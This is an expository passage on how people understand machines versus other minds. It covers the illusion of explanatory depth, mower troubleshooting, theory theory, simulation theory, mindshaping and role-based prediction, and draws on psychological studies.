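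People judge some other kinds of knowledge much more accurately. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) summarises comparisons in which the illusion was far smaller for facts, such as national capitals, and for stories, such as the plots of films, and was absent for procedures, such as cooking pasta. Using a machine is mostly a matter of following a procedure, so an owner who says she knows how to start her mower is probably right, though she may well be wrong if she says she knows how it works.

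Ylikoski lists four causes that Keil has suggested for the illusion. First, people mistake what they can see for what they know. Someone standing over a bicycle can trace the chain from the pedals to the back wheel, and may not realise how much of this comes from looking. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion most robust for things with visible mechanisms. Second, people confuse levels of explanation. They know that the brakes stop the car and feel that they understand brakes, although they couldn't say what the brake lines do. Third, explanations have no obvious end, so it is hard to test whether one can explain something, whereas anyone can check whether they know the capital of Peru by trying to name it. Fourth, people so seldom have to explain a lock or a toilet that they have no record of past failures to learn from.

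### Ignorance or a misunderstood question?

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suggested a simpler explanation, that the participants had misunderstood what they were rating. Someone asked to rate how well she understands a zipper may think about what a zipper does, and learn only later that the researchers meant how the teeth and slider work. Everyday English encourages this misunderstanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of a person who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. That person wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works.

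To test the idea, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz gave 83 undergraduates a list of 15 objects. Some received the original instructions, and others were asked to rate how well they understood each object's physical workings. All the students then explained a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. With the more specific instructions, the illusion disappeared for the pump and shrank for the zipper. The students explained only two objects, but the result suggests that a good part of the illusion comes from people answering an easier question than the one the researchers meant to ask.

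Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had hoped to draw out hidden knowledge by having some students compare each object with similar things before explaining it, but the explanations stayed shallow and the illusion grew. Their objection therefore concerns the size of the illusion, and doesn't suggest that people know more about mechanisms than Rozenblit and Keil thought. This ignorance is what matters for the contrast between machines and persons. The illusion helps explain why that contrast looked so obvious, since people who overrate their knowledge of mowers will naturally think that they understand mowers by knowing how they work.

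Researchers have since found the illusion in children and experts, and about subjects other than machines, such as government policies. Gaviria and Corredor studied it with 262 Colombian students, who rated their understanding of events in their country's history. Some of the students did this under time pressure while holding patterns of dots and strings of syllables in memory. Gaviria and Corredor expected the illusion to be larger for events that people feel they ought to be able to explain, as in their own earlier work, and expected the memory load to strengthen this effect, but they found neither result. In an exploratory analysis, students under heavy load who did worse on the memory tasks tended to have a larger illusion, but this needs to be tested in a separate study.

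### Zippers and depression

People who overrate their understanding of locks and history might also overrate their understanding of the mind. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, ran the experiment with one group of about fifty people explaining devices, such as how a zipper works, and another explaining mental disorders, such as how the different symptoms of depression develop. Both groups rated their understanding lower after trying to explain, but the drop was larger for devices.

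At the start, people rated their understanding of devices well above their understanding of disorders. After they had tried to explain them, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Zeveney and Marsh suggest that people confuse what they know with what somebody else knows. People may feel that they understand zippers because somebody does, but they are less tempted to feel this about depression. When asked on a 7-point scale whether they agreed that "we fully understand" each topic, people gave devices an average of 4.42 and disorders 3.55. The suggestion also fits other researchers' earlier finding that people who had just looked up explanations on the internet became more confident that they could explain quite different things. The evidence from the ratings is less clear. People who thought society understood a topic well also rated their own understanding higher, but they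 did so both before explaining it and afterwards, when the illusion should have gone.

In a second experiment, 100 people rated their understanding of eight disorders. Half of them then explained each disorder, and their average rating fell from 2.98 to 2.31. The other half listed as many of each disorder's characteristics as they could, and their average barely changed, from 2.97 to 3.02. Trying to explain a disorder apparently lowered people's confidence in a way that just thinking hard about it did not.

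The experiment asked how the symptoms of depression develop, which nobody needs to know to predict that a neighbour will mow on Saturday. It therefore doesn't quite compare understanding machines with understanding people. Asking people to explain why a friend had changed jobs would be a closer comparison. Still, the experiment does undermine the idea that people have causal models of machines and none of minds. People were more confident that they could explain how the machines worked, but much of that extra confidence disappeared when they tried.

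### Getting by with coarse knowledge

Keil calls people's intuitive theories of the world "a mess". A child may insist that all birds fly, that a penguin is a bird and that penguins can't fly. Adults understand locks and toilets little better, yet they live among thousands of devices and mostly get what they want from them. Keil thinks this is because they rarely need to know how the devices work. They only need to know what a device is for, roughly what kind of cause matters to it, and whom to ask about the rest.

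People can often tell what kind of cause matters without being able to say how it works. Keil imagines that an unfamiliar kind of flu strikes a dozen people, all of whom had striped shirts on that day. No one would consult an expert on people in striped shirts. But if they all had diabetes, it would make sense to consult a diabetes specialist, and people can see this without any idea how diabetes might make influenza worse.

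Keil tested this sense of where there is something to know. He asked 25 adults and 77 children, from kindergarten to fourth grade, how much various topics needed an expert. Half the topics, such as dogs that are good at hunting, had a rich causal structure. The rest had almost none, such as dogs with red collars, where there is nothing to find out beyond the collar. The kindergartners could tell the difference only for manufactured things, such as cars with hybrid engines versus cars with more bugs on the right side of the windscreen than the left. By second grade the children could also do it for living things and for natural phenomena like clouds and fires, and the fourth graders were close to the adults. Keil warns that the study was preliminary, with only two pairs of topics of each kind, and that some children objected that clouds aren't shaped like teddy bears.

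Children are also curious about mechanisms, which seems odd if they remember so little about them. *Running on Empty?* suggests that this curiosity helps them develop a sense of much more general causal patterns. A girl who asks her father how the mower works may soon forget what he said about the piston but still remember that engines burn something and get hot, and that a mechanic can repair them when they break.

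Highly educated people also rely on others in this way. Keil describes a biologist who studies how cells move and depends on an expert in fluorescence microscopy, who depends on an expert in optics. Most researchers who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the signals become a picture. A mower mechanic is presumably in the same position. He knows that the ignition coil makes the spark and how to tell when it has failed, but he may know very little about electromagnetism.

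Ylikoski adds that the feeling of understanding is useful, though unreliable, because it helps people decide when to stop looking for more information. Learning everything about a toilet would take a long time and would not change how one flushes it.

Coarse knowledge of this kind is also a cognitive shortcut. People therefore use shortcuts to understand both mowers and neighbours, so the difference between the two cases must be something else.

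### The mower that will not start

To use a petrol mower, the owner holds the safety lever against the handle, presses the rubber primer bulb a few times and pulls the cord. She doesn't need to know why this works, because the makers designed the controls for people who don't. The design stance is all she needs as long as the mower works as they intended.

One Saturday she pulls the mower's cord ten times and nothing happens. From the design stance, she can conclude only that something is wrong. Her coarse knowledge of how the mower works gives her a few things to check. She looks in the tank, because she knows that engines need petrol, and makes sure she is holding the lever properly. It doesn't occur to her that the new paint on the shed might be the cause. If there is petrol in the tank and the lever is down, she has probably run out of ideas and will take the mower to a repair shop.

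The mechanic has a causal model of the engine. A petrol engine burns a mixture of fuel and air inside a cylinder. The carburettor mixes the two, the piston draws the mixture in and compresses it, and the spark plug ignites it. The burning gas drives the piston down, which turns the blade. The engine therefore won't run if fuel, air, a spark or compression is missing.

Each of these can be missing for several reasons. Petrol that has stood in the tank all winter goes stale and can leave a gum that blocks the narrow passages of the carburettor. A filter clogged with grass lets in too little air. The spark plug may be dirty or its lead loose, or the cable from the safety lever may have slipped, so that the ignition stays off even when the owner squeezes the lever. If a valve leaks or the rings around the piston have worn, the mixture escapes before it can burn properly, and the cord may feel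 unusually easy to pull.

The mechanic can work out what he would see if each of these were the cause, so he doesn't have to go through them all in order. He pulls the cord a few times and takes out the spark plug. If it is wet with petrol, fuel is reaching the cylinder, and he will look next at the spark or the air filter. If the plug is dry, he suspects the fuel supply. He puts a little fresh petrol straight into the cylinder, puts the plug back and pulls again. If the engine fires for a second or two and dies, it must have a spark, some air and reasonable compression. The fault must then be somewhere between the tank and the cylinder, most likely in the carburettor.

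Ylikoski uses "understanding" to mean this ability to say what would happen if something were different. Understanding comes in degrees, and one rough measure is how many different failures a person can fix. By that measure, the owner understands her mower, since she can make it start, stop and cut, but the mechanic understands it much better.

Asking the mower what is wrong doesn't help either. Some machines do report their own faults, such as a printer that displays a message about a paper jam, but they can report only the faults their makers fitted sensors to detect. Telling the printer that a document is urgent won't clear the jam. People do plead with machines, and sometimes treat them as if they had minds, but they still look for physical causes, such as a lack of petrol in the mower.

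### The neighbour who does not mow

Now suppose the mower works. It is a dry Saturday afternoon and the grass is long, but the neighbour who said she would mow is reading in a deckchair. The man next door expected her to have started by now. He knows even less about her brain than most owners know about carburettors, but he can find out why she isn't mowing without learning about it. He asks her, and she says that the couple across the road have only just got their baby to sleep.

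From her answer, he learns that she believes the noise would wake the baby and that she doesn't want to wake it. He can now predict that she will mow later in the afternoon. He also has a way to change what she does. If he has just seen the couple drive off with the baby, he can tell her, and she may well start mowing. If he hasn't, he can mention that heavy rain is forecast for Sunday and let her weigh that against the risk of waking the baby.

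He has intervened on a very complicated mechanism without knowing where in it her belief about the baby is or what form it takes. Ylikoski also treats this kind of success as a measure of understanding, and says that the better someone understands a person, the better they cooperate and communicate with her. The man can explain why she isn't mowing, predict what she will do next and perhaps change her behavior, so it would be odd to say he doesn't understand why she isn't mowing just because he can't describe what is going on in her head.

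Keil's question of whom to ask therefore has an unusual answer when the puzzle is a person. The owner of the mower had to find somebody else who knew about mowers, but the man next door can usually start with the neighbour herself, who is there and easy to ask. Her answer may be unreliable, because she may be using the baby as an excuse or may not really know why she would rather sit in the sun.

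If she answers that the mower won't start, he can stop thinking about her wishes and look at the spark plug. But asking her doesn't always help. If she hasn't mown the lawn, opened her post or answered the door for a month, and can't say why, telling her that rain is coming probably won't make much difference, and he may need to ask a doctor instead. Explaining cases like this takes a causal account of the mind, and Zeveney and Marsh's participants were comparatively ready to admit they didn't have one.

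### What fills the gap

People understand both machines and each other only shallowly, and in both cases they rely on something other than knowledge of the mechanism. Other people have much of the knowledge that a mower's owner lacks. The makers used it to arrange the controls, and a mechanic can supply more of it for a fee. A man fills the gap in his understanding of his neighbour by assuming that she will do what makes sense to her, and by listening to what she says.

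People also respond differently when a prediction about a machine fails than when one about a person does. When the mower doesn't start, the owner or someone she pays eventually has to examine the valves and jets. When the neighbour doesn't mow, the man next door usually concludes, as Dennett says people do, that he was wrong about something she believed or wanted, and he makes a new prediction in the same terms. He considers the mechanism behind her behaviour only when no plausible belief or desire would explain it, or when changing her mind makes no difference.

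The owner knows little about how her mower works, but a full account exists, and she can find someone who has it by calling the repair shop. Nobody has a comparable account of the owner herself, so the man next door had to predict her behaviour without one.

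## Why does so little information about a person suffice?

The neighbour's remark that she will mow on Saturday contains too little information to support a detailed prediction by itself, so the man next door must get the rest from somewhere else. He may know a general theory of how minds work, or he may use his own mind as a model of hers. She may also have learned, as he has, to behave in ways that other people can anticipate, which would leave him less to work out.

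### A stored theory of minds

The *theory theory* is the view that people have general principles about minds that they apply to everyone they meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997, revised 2017) gives two examples. If someone is facing an object and her eyes work and the light is good, she will see it. If she wants something and believes that a certain action will get it, she will decide to do it. Both principles hold only when all else is equal. Someone who knows enough principles like these needs few facts about any particular person, just as an engineer who knows how steel expands needs only a rail's length and the temperature to work out how big a gap to leave.

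Few people could recite the principles. Theory theorists say that the knowledge is tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar. (The name is deliberately odd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adam Morton introduced it in 1980 to point out that the claim that folk psychology is a theory is itself a theory, and not obviously a true one.)

Theory theorists disagree about where the principles come from. Nativists think most of them are innate, and many place them in a *module*, a mechanism that does only this job and can't draw on most of what the person knows, which makes it fast. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think each child works the theory out by collecting evidence and revising hypotheses, much as a scientist would. Cecilia Heyes compares it to reading, which children learn from the people around them rather than inherit.

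If children learn folk psychology, those who grow up hearing different kinds of talk might learn it in a different order, and to some extent they do. In studies of more than 500 preschoolers in the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany, 80% understood that people can have different beliefs about the same thing before they understood that a person can lack knowledge of it. Chinese and Iranian children learned these in the opposite order. This supports the view that children learn folk psychology, although a nativist can reply that conversation only affects how an innate theory matures.

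### The false-belief task

Psychologists have tested children's understanding of belief mainly with the *false-belief task*, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A child watches a puppet called Maxi, whose mother puts his chocolate in one cupboard, then moves it to another while he is out. The experimenter asks where Maxi will look for it when he returns. Maxi has to be wrong about where the chocolate is, because otherwise a child could answer correctly by giving its actual location, without thinking about Maxi's mind.

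None of the children between three and four answered correctly. Later versions of the task have produced much the same pattern in well over a hundred studies. Three-year-olds usually say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is, and most children get it right by four or five. Many theory theorists concluded that children acquire the concept of belief, the last main part of their theory, at about four.

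In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported a result that seemed to contradict this. Infants of 15 months watched an actor hide a toy in a green box. The toy then slid into a yellow box, and the actor either saw it move or didn't. The infants looked longer when she reached into the box where, given what she had seen, she had no reason to expect the toy.

Some theory theorists take this to show that infants already have the concept of belief, and that three-year-olds fail Maxi's test because answering the question demands too much memory, language and self-control. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill suggest that people have two theories, a quick and limited one from infancy and a fuller one that develops later. But infants may understand less than either explanation assumes. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that infants could pass some of these tests by tracking only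 whether the actor knows something, with no idea of what she wrongly believes.

Other laboratories have also failed to reproduce the results of several such tests. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), researchers from many laboratories recorded where people looked just before an agent acted. Where the 703 adults looked depended on whether the agent knew the relevant fact. The researchers found no such difference among the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, although toddlers in pilot studies had looked ahead to an agent's goal. The toddlers may have understood more than they showed, but ignorance should be easier to understand than false belief. The claim that babies understand false belief therefore looks less secure now than it did in 2005.

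The results with older children are much firmer. By about five, most children in Western countries can predict what someone will do from a belief the child knows is false. The task doesn't show how they do it. Three-year-olds may fail because their theory doesn't include false beliefs. But they may equally have no theory, and fail because they can't yet set aside what they know and imagine that the chocolate is still in the first cupboard.

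### Mistakes as evidence

The best argument for a stored theory is that people make the kind of mistakes a slightly wrong theory would produce. *Against simulation* (Saxe, 2005) begins with an example from physics. Many people who draw the path of an inner tube leaving a spiral waterslide show it still curving through the air, and almost nobody shows it curving the other way. Someone who slid a toy tube down a scale model might measure badly, but the errors would fall evenly on both sides of the right answer. The errors in the drawings nearly all go one way because people are applying a false principle about motion.

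Young children make similar mistakes about minds. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult sat in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Both saw a bead go from the round dish into a bag under cover, but only the child knew that it was green. The experimenter asked the child what colour the adult thought it was. The adult couldn't know, so the best answer was "red or green". The great majority of the children said that she thought it was red, and none said yellow. They seem to have reasoned that people who don't know something get it wrong. (The same false principle would get a child through some false-belief tests, since a Maxi who is bound to be wrong will go to the empty cupboard.)

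Saxe also points out that two-year-olds can reason about desires that differ from their own, but need at least another year before they can do the same with beliefs. Since they have had both beliefs and desires of their own all along, Saxe concludes that the difference must lie in their concepts.

The main objection to the theory theory is that people may not need a theory. They already have a mechanism that turns beliefs and desires into decisions, because they make decisions themselves. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, asks why a system would build a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in. The theory's principles also have endless exceptions. One principle might be that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar. Anyone can think of days when he wouldn't be, such as the day his dog died, but they probably do so by imagining being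 Jimmy rather than by consulting a longer list of rules.

### One's own mind as a model

Gordon and Jane Heal proposed *simulation theory*, which Alvin Goldman soon took up. It is the view that people predict one another mainly by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Suppose the man next door knows that his neighbour has guests coming on Sunday and that she thinks a baby is asleep across the road. To predict when she will mow, he first pretends to want what she wants and believe what she believes. He has no guests coming and may not care about grass, so he has to set some of his own attitudes aside. He then applies his ordinary decision-making to the pretend beliefs and desires, and decides to wait until the baby wakes up. Because the decision is only pretend, he doesn't act on it. He attributes it to her and expects her to mow later in the afternoon.

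Goldman and Gordon disagree about how a man who imagines himself as his neighbour gets from his pretend decision to a judgement about her. Goldman thinks he looks inward, recognises what state he is in, and judges that she is in the same state. Gordon thinks he needn't look inward. Someone who wonders whether he believes that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield simply considers whether Manchester is bigger. In the same way, the man can find out what his neighbour believes by imagining himself as her and considering what is true from her position.

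If either of them is right, that explains how the man manages without a causal model of her. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can work it out from the plane's specifications and aerodynamic theory, or build a model plane and test it. Testing the model takes far less theory, because the engineer can observe how the air affects the wings instead of calculating it. Predicting another person doesn't even require building a model, because the man next door already has a mechanism much like his neighbour's in his own head. He can run it without knowing how it works, as he does whenever he makes a decision of his own.

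Dennett doubted that simulating another person was a real alternative to having a theory. If he pretended to be a suspension bridge and wondered what he would do when the wind blew, his answer would depend on his knowledge of physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people resemble each other much more than they resemble bridges, so one person can run the same process as another instead of theorising about it. Frank Jackson then objected that the predictor must at least assume that people are alike, which is already a small theory. But just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure whether or not anyone knows about that structure, simulation could work because people are alike, whether or not anyone assumes it.

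Some of the best evidence for simulation concerns emotions. People with Huntington's disease, which damages the brain, have difficulty feeling disgust and recognising it in other people's faces, even though they can see the faces and know what disgust is. This makes sense if people normally recognise disgust by feeling a trace of it. However, the same patients can recognise disgust from visual clues other than faces, so simulation can't be the only method.

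Brain scans have also shown that part of the brain is active both when people smell something foul and when they watch a disgusted face. Saxe (2009), in *The neural evidence for simulation is weaker than I think you think it is*, accepts that one person's mental state can produce a matching state in an observer. But that helps with prediction only if the observer uses the matching state to work out what the other person feels, and similar patterns of brain activity don't show that the observer does so.

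Simulation theorists also predict that people will often attribute their own beliefs to others, because setting those beliefs aside takes effort. People do tend to assume that others know what they know, a mistake that psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Theory theorists explain this differently. In *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, Wang and Leslie tracked the eye movements of preschoolers and adults during false-belief tests without words, and found that both groups were biased towards their own beliefs. They suggest that the bias is part of the theory itself, which starts from the assumption that other people share one's beliefs. This is a sensible first guess, since most everyday beliefs are true.

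The maze experiments described earlier also do not settle whether people use a theory of how agents plan or run their own planning in reverse. Baker and colleagues interpreted their results as evidence of such a theory but, as Gordon notes, acknowledged the other possibility.

The main objection to simulation theory is that people make mistakes about each other that someone with a working copy of the mechanism shouldn't make. Saxe describes a study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich in which husbands and wives separately rated how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage. They tended to take as much responsibility for bad events as for good, but each expected the other to claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who didn't know the couples expected this even more strongly. Anyone who had simulated their spouse should have expected answers as even-handed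 as their own. The participants seem to have relied instead on the cynical principle that people flatter themselves.

Simulation theorists usually blame such errors on the inputs, such as a belief that the predictor forgot to set aside. This explains the curse of knowledge but not the answers about the beads. A child who successfully imagined being the adult would say that the adult didn't know the colour, and a child who failed would say that the adult thought it was green, but the children said red. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* argues that simulation theory can also account for systematic errors, including the tendency to expect too much or too little rationality of other people. Even so, the simplest explanation of the bead result is that the children were applying a false rule.

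### When the other person is different

If people use themselves as models, their predictions should be worse for people who are less like them, though they can correct for some differences. For example, a voter who thinks candidate A is the obvious choice may consider how an acquaintance talks and dresses, try to imagine being that sort of person, and find himself choosing candidate B.

Imagination can't correct for every difference. Heal says that nobody can work out a drug's effects on someone's mind by simulation, and that the predictor has to know something about the drug. The predictor could take it too, but that wouldn't count as simulation. She therefore limits simulation to changes of mind that make rational sense, such as deciding to phone a sushi restaurant because one wants sushi.

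Gordon now thinks that people understand others by starting from the world rather than from themselves. When a woman steps aside because there is a puddle in her path, an onlooker who can see the puddle doesn't need to think about her beliefs. If a man engrossed in his phone walks straight into it, the onlooker has to recognise that the puddle wasn't among the facts the man was acting on. Gordon compares this to video compression, in which each frame begins as a copy of the one before and only the changes need encoding. This would save both computation and information. It should work best in small groups whose members find the same things dangerous or attractive, and Gordon expects it to need far more correction between people from distant cultures.

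### People who make themselves predictable

Theory theorists and simulation theorists both take a person's mind as given and ask how others find out about it. The philosopher Victoria McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, thinks this leaves out much of the explanation. On her *regulative view*, people can predict each other in large part because they learn to form and control their own beliefs, desires and actions according to shared standards.

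McGeer compares the process to learning chess. A beginner learns the rules and then, through practice and correction, learns to think as chess players do. She can then see what other players are up to, and they can see what she is up to, which someone who has never learned the game can't do. If her opponent moves a rook diagonally, she tells him he can't do that, or asks whether she has misunderstood the rules, rather than trying to work out what unusual rules he is following.

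The standards of folk psychology concern what to believe on the evidence, what to want, and what to do given those beliefs and desires. Adults teach them to children all the time, often without noticing. A father who says "You can't be cross with your brother, he wasn't even here" is teaching his daughter when it makes sense to be cross. Adults also correct each other, for example by asking how anyone could believe such a thing after seeing the evidence.

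People also correct themselves. McGeer thinks that when the neighbour says she wants to mow on Saturday, she is making up her mind, and will then try to act as she has said. She may not be reporting a desire she found by looking inward. If she feels lazy on Saturday, she may mow anyway, because people who repeatedly fail to do what they say come to seem odd or irrational. According to McGeer, people can usually speak with authority about their own minds because it is partly up to them whether what they say turns out to be true. This would also help to explain why Fodor's "ask me!" is such good advice.

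McGeer draws her evidence mostly from everyday life. People can tell that a squirrel runs up a tree because it fears a barking dog. But they understand much better why Dr Jones darts into her office when a scheming colleague approaches, although human behaviour is far more complex. McGeer concedes that language explains some of this difference, since Dr Jones can say what she is thinking. People also have more trouble understanding those from unfamiliar cultures, who have learned different standards. For example, looking someone in the eye may express respect in one setting and disrespect in another.

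She also points out that non-autistic people have as much trouble understanding autistic people as autistic people have understanding them. If the only problem were that autistic people lack a theory of mind, non-autistic people should be able to use theirs to understand them. This is a good argument against some versions of the theory theory, but a weaker one against simulation theory, because people whose minds work differently are poor models of each other.

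The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki defends a similar view. He uses *mindshaping* for the ways people make one another's minds more alike, including imitation, teaching and pressure to conform. He describes concepts such as belief as tools that make people better thinkers and easier to predict. According to Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, Zawidzki thinks that without mindshaping, people's minds would differ in indefinitely many ways, and working out what others think would take too much computation.

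Mindshaping may therefore help explain how an observer knows which few goals to consider, which inverse planning left unexplained. If the woman walking towards her shed and the man watching her grew up with the same habits, the few goals that occur to him are likely to include hers.

The main objection is that people can't shape minds without first understanding them. The father has to notice that his daughter is cross, and with whom, before he can tell her that she shouldn't be. Zawidzki holds that mindshaping makes mentalizing possible, so he needs mindshaping to work without it. Simple imitation may not require mentalizing, but correcting someone's reasons surely does. Some philosophers conclude that mindshaping and mentalizing depend on each other.

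Squirrels are another difficulty, because nobody has trained them. McGeer answers that any flexible animal that survives must more or less believe what its evidence supports and do what serves its needs, even if it has no idea that there are standards for this. That explains why squirrels are fairly predictable, but people still need a theory or a simulation to work out what a squirrel will do.

### Comparing and combining the explanations

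All three explanations work for the neighbour, who has much the same theory of minds as the man next door, the same kind of brain and a similar upbringing. They have different implications for someone who lacks one of these.

| What the predictor relies on | The other has no theory of minds | The other's mind works differently | The other learned different standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored theory | Makes no difference if the other behaves as the theory describes | Predictions fail where the principles don't apply, until the predictor learns new ones | Principles about local customs fail, but the general ones still hold |
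| The predictor's own mind | Makes no difference | Predictions get worse, and the predictor needs extra knowledge | Predictions are good only if the predictor can imagine having learned those standards |
| Shared training | Only rough predictions are possible if the other can't grasp the standards | Makes no difference if the other has learned the standards | Only rough predictions are possible |

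Simulation would be a poor guide to a creature like Churchland's Martian, whose mind is quite different from ours. But McGeer's view implies that the Martian would be easy to predict, whatever was going on inside it, if it had grown up on Earth and learned to give reasons and keep its word.

Real cases rarely separate the three explanations clearly. Trouble in understanding a visitor from a distant culture fits all of them, because he has learned different standards and the predictor may also have the wrong principles about him or be unable to imagine his point of view. Dogs and babies are more informative because people predict them moderately well even though they have had little or no training in giving reasons, so shared training can't be the whole explanation.

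According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most researchers now accept some combination of theory and simulation, but the evidence doesn't yet establish what each contributes. Nichols and Stich give theory the main role and simulation a supporting one, while Goldman and Heal do the reverse. Saxe favours a combination in which the predictor needs a theory to work out which of his own beliefs to replace before he can simulate someone correctly. To simulate the neighbour in her deckchair, for example, the man next door has to know that if she was indoors when the couple drove off with the baby, she can't have seen them.

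There is less agreement about mindshaping. McGeer thinks that people use folk psychology mainly to regulate one another and that prediction is secondary, which many theory theorists and simulation theorists would reject. They can more easily accept the weaker claim that shared training makes people easier to predict, because it concerns how people behave and not how others predict them. Whether the man next door applies a theory or imagines himself in the deckchair, he will predict his neighbour better if her parents taught her to think about other people's babies and to do what she says she will.

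## When do people use something simpler than beliefs and desires?

A man whose neighbour has mown her lawn every Saturday since May expects her to mow it this Saturday too. He can predict this from her past behaviour, without needing to theorise about her mind or imagine being her. She makes the same kind of prediction when she expects the mower to start because it has started before.

*Pluralists* about folk psychology think that much everyday prediction doesn't involve attributing beliefs and desires. Kristin Andrews argues in *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012) that this is only one of many ways people predict each other, and José Luis Bermúdez made a similar case earlier in *The Domain of Folk Psychology* (2003). A diner who recognises the man approaching her table as a waiter already knows roughly what he will do. Someone who cooperates with people who cooperated last time, and refuses those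 who cheated, has to remember what they did but doesn't have to work out why.

Pluralists accept that people sometimes reason about beliefs and desires, but think this is rare. If pluralists are right, theory theorists and simulation theorists have been arguing about a fairly small part of social life.

### Habits, traits, groups and scripts

Past behaviour is an easy guide to what someone will do, but it is little help when circumstances change. A man who knows only what his neighbour usually does on Saturdays can't predict what she will do if her sister goes into hospital.

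People rely on such records even when they have better information. Aaron Baker, Khushi Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents in roles*, showed participants a freelance worker called Teal choosing between two tasks each hour for four hours. (This is not the Baker of the maze experiments.) Two of the four tasks paid. Participants rated how much Teal liked each task and cared about the job. An observer using inverse planning would consider what Teal had turned down and notice that pay explains some of the choices. A much simpler rule is to count how often Teal chose each task.

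The researchers picked 20 sets of choices on which the two methods disagreed and showed them to 50 people. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the simple count and only 0.16 with the inverse planning model. But people weren't only counting, because when Teal had chosen a paid and an unpaid task equally often, they tended to think Teal liked the paid one less, as the inverse planning model implied. The participants were still attributing desires to Teal, so the experiment is better evidence that people save computation within belief-desire reasoning than that they do without it.

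A character trait covers more situations than a record does. If a colleague is punctual at work, her friends can expect her to be on time for dinner, even if they have never invited her before. They don't need to know whether she is afraid of giving offence or just hates rushing. (People also expect traits to carry over to new situations more than they really do.)

When Malle and Holbrook (2012) asked participants what they could infer from one piece of behaviour, participants were quickest to infer whether it was intentional and what the person wanted, slower to infer what the person believed, and slowest to infer anything about personality. A single trait word covers a lot of behaviour, but it probably saves effort only once the observer knows the person well enough to have a trait in mind.

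People can also predict a stranger's traits or behavior from the group they think he or she belongs to. Shutts and Kalish (2021) give the example of American teenagers who expect "jocks" to be strong but dumb and "nerds" to be smart but awkward. Very young children do something similar with groups they have just heard of. In four studies with 235 children, Rhodes (2012) introduced made-up groups and asked who would do what to whom. Knowing only which group each person was in, children between three and five expected people to harm members of the other group rather than their own, but to help both groups equally often.

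Sometimes an observer can predict what people will do from the situation, without considering their beliefs or desires. Nearly everyone who steps into a lift turns to face the door. Other situations have a *script*, a sequence of actions that people expect. In a restaurant, customers sit down, order, eat and pay, usually in that order. *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships* gives a less obvious example. When two people of different rank arrange a meeting, many Americans expect the junior one to walk to the senior one's office, and they can expect this without having seen the two together.

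How much people use each method seems to vary between cultures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in some places people explain behaviour largely by traits, situations or supernatural causes. In many Pacific societies, people say that it is impossible or extremely difficult to know what others think or feel. When reading a picture book to a child, European and American mothers are more likely to say that a bear is sad, while Chinese mothers are more likely to say that he has tears on his face. These differences give some support to pluralism, since people in all these places manage to live together. But people who seldom talk about beliefs may still consider others' beliefs when predicting what they will do.

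### Cashiers and referees

When a footballer kicks the ball over the touchline, the referee gives a throw-in to the other team. A spectator who knows the rules can predict this without knowing anything about that particular referee.

Julian Jara-Ettinger, who helped develop the naive utility calculus, now thinks that predictions like this depend on a separate mental ability. In *The Institutional Stance*, Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue that people have two equally powerful intuitive theories of social life. People use the mentalistic stance for relatively unconstrained behaviour, such as what a woman does with a free afternoon, and explain it by what she thinks and wants. They use the *institutional stance* for behaviour that rules constrain, and see a group as a set of connected roles, each with rules about what its holder must, may or must not do.

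Jara-Ettinger and Dunham compare this ability to a grammar. A speaker can understand a new sentence because she knows how words combine. Similarly, they think a newcomer can understand an unfamiliar organisation by working out how its roles fit together. They think the ability appears early in childhood and that other social animals have simpler forms of it. They also point out that people who can think about institutions can change them or invent new ones, as children do when they agree on the rules of a game.

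Roles also determine what an action counts as. Noyes, Keil and Dunham, in *Institutional Actors*, give the examples of signing an executive order and officiating at a wedding, which a person can do only in the right role. Similarly, football players stop when the referee blows a whistle but keep playing when a spectator blows one.

In *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, Aaron Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger tested how readily people use roles. They had 300 people read short stories a few words at a time, pressing the space bar to continue. In one story, the reader is at a car repair shop with a mechanic and another customer, and puts car keys and a phone on the counter. People read the end of the story quickly if the mechanic took the keys, and more slowly if the mechanic took the phone or the other customer took the keys. Later, 91% correctly remembered who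 had taken the object when a mechanic, cashier or server had done what people in that job normally do, compared with 70% when the person who took it had no role that explained doing so.

The same researchers published three experiments of this kind in August 2026, which Silicon Canals describes in *I need this truck moved, you're making me late for work*. In the third, people read stories in which they started dealing with one person and finished with another. In one story, a postal worker's truck is blocking the reader's car, and ten minutes later the reader complains to a different postal worker. People read this about as fast as a version in which they dealt with the same customer throughout. When one customer replaced another, people took about a fifth of a second longer to read the last few words. Readers seem to treat postal workers as more interchangeable than customers.

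These experiments show that people have expectations about roles, but not that they rely on these expectations instead of thinking about minds. The stories named each role outright. According to Silicon Canals, the researchers say their results don't imply that reasoning about roles is faster than reasoning about mental states.

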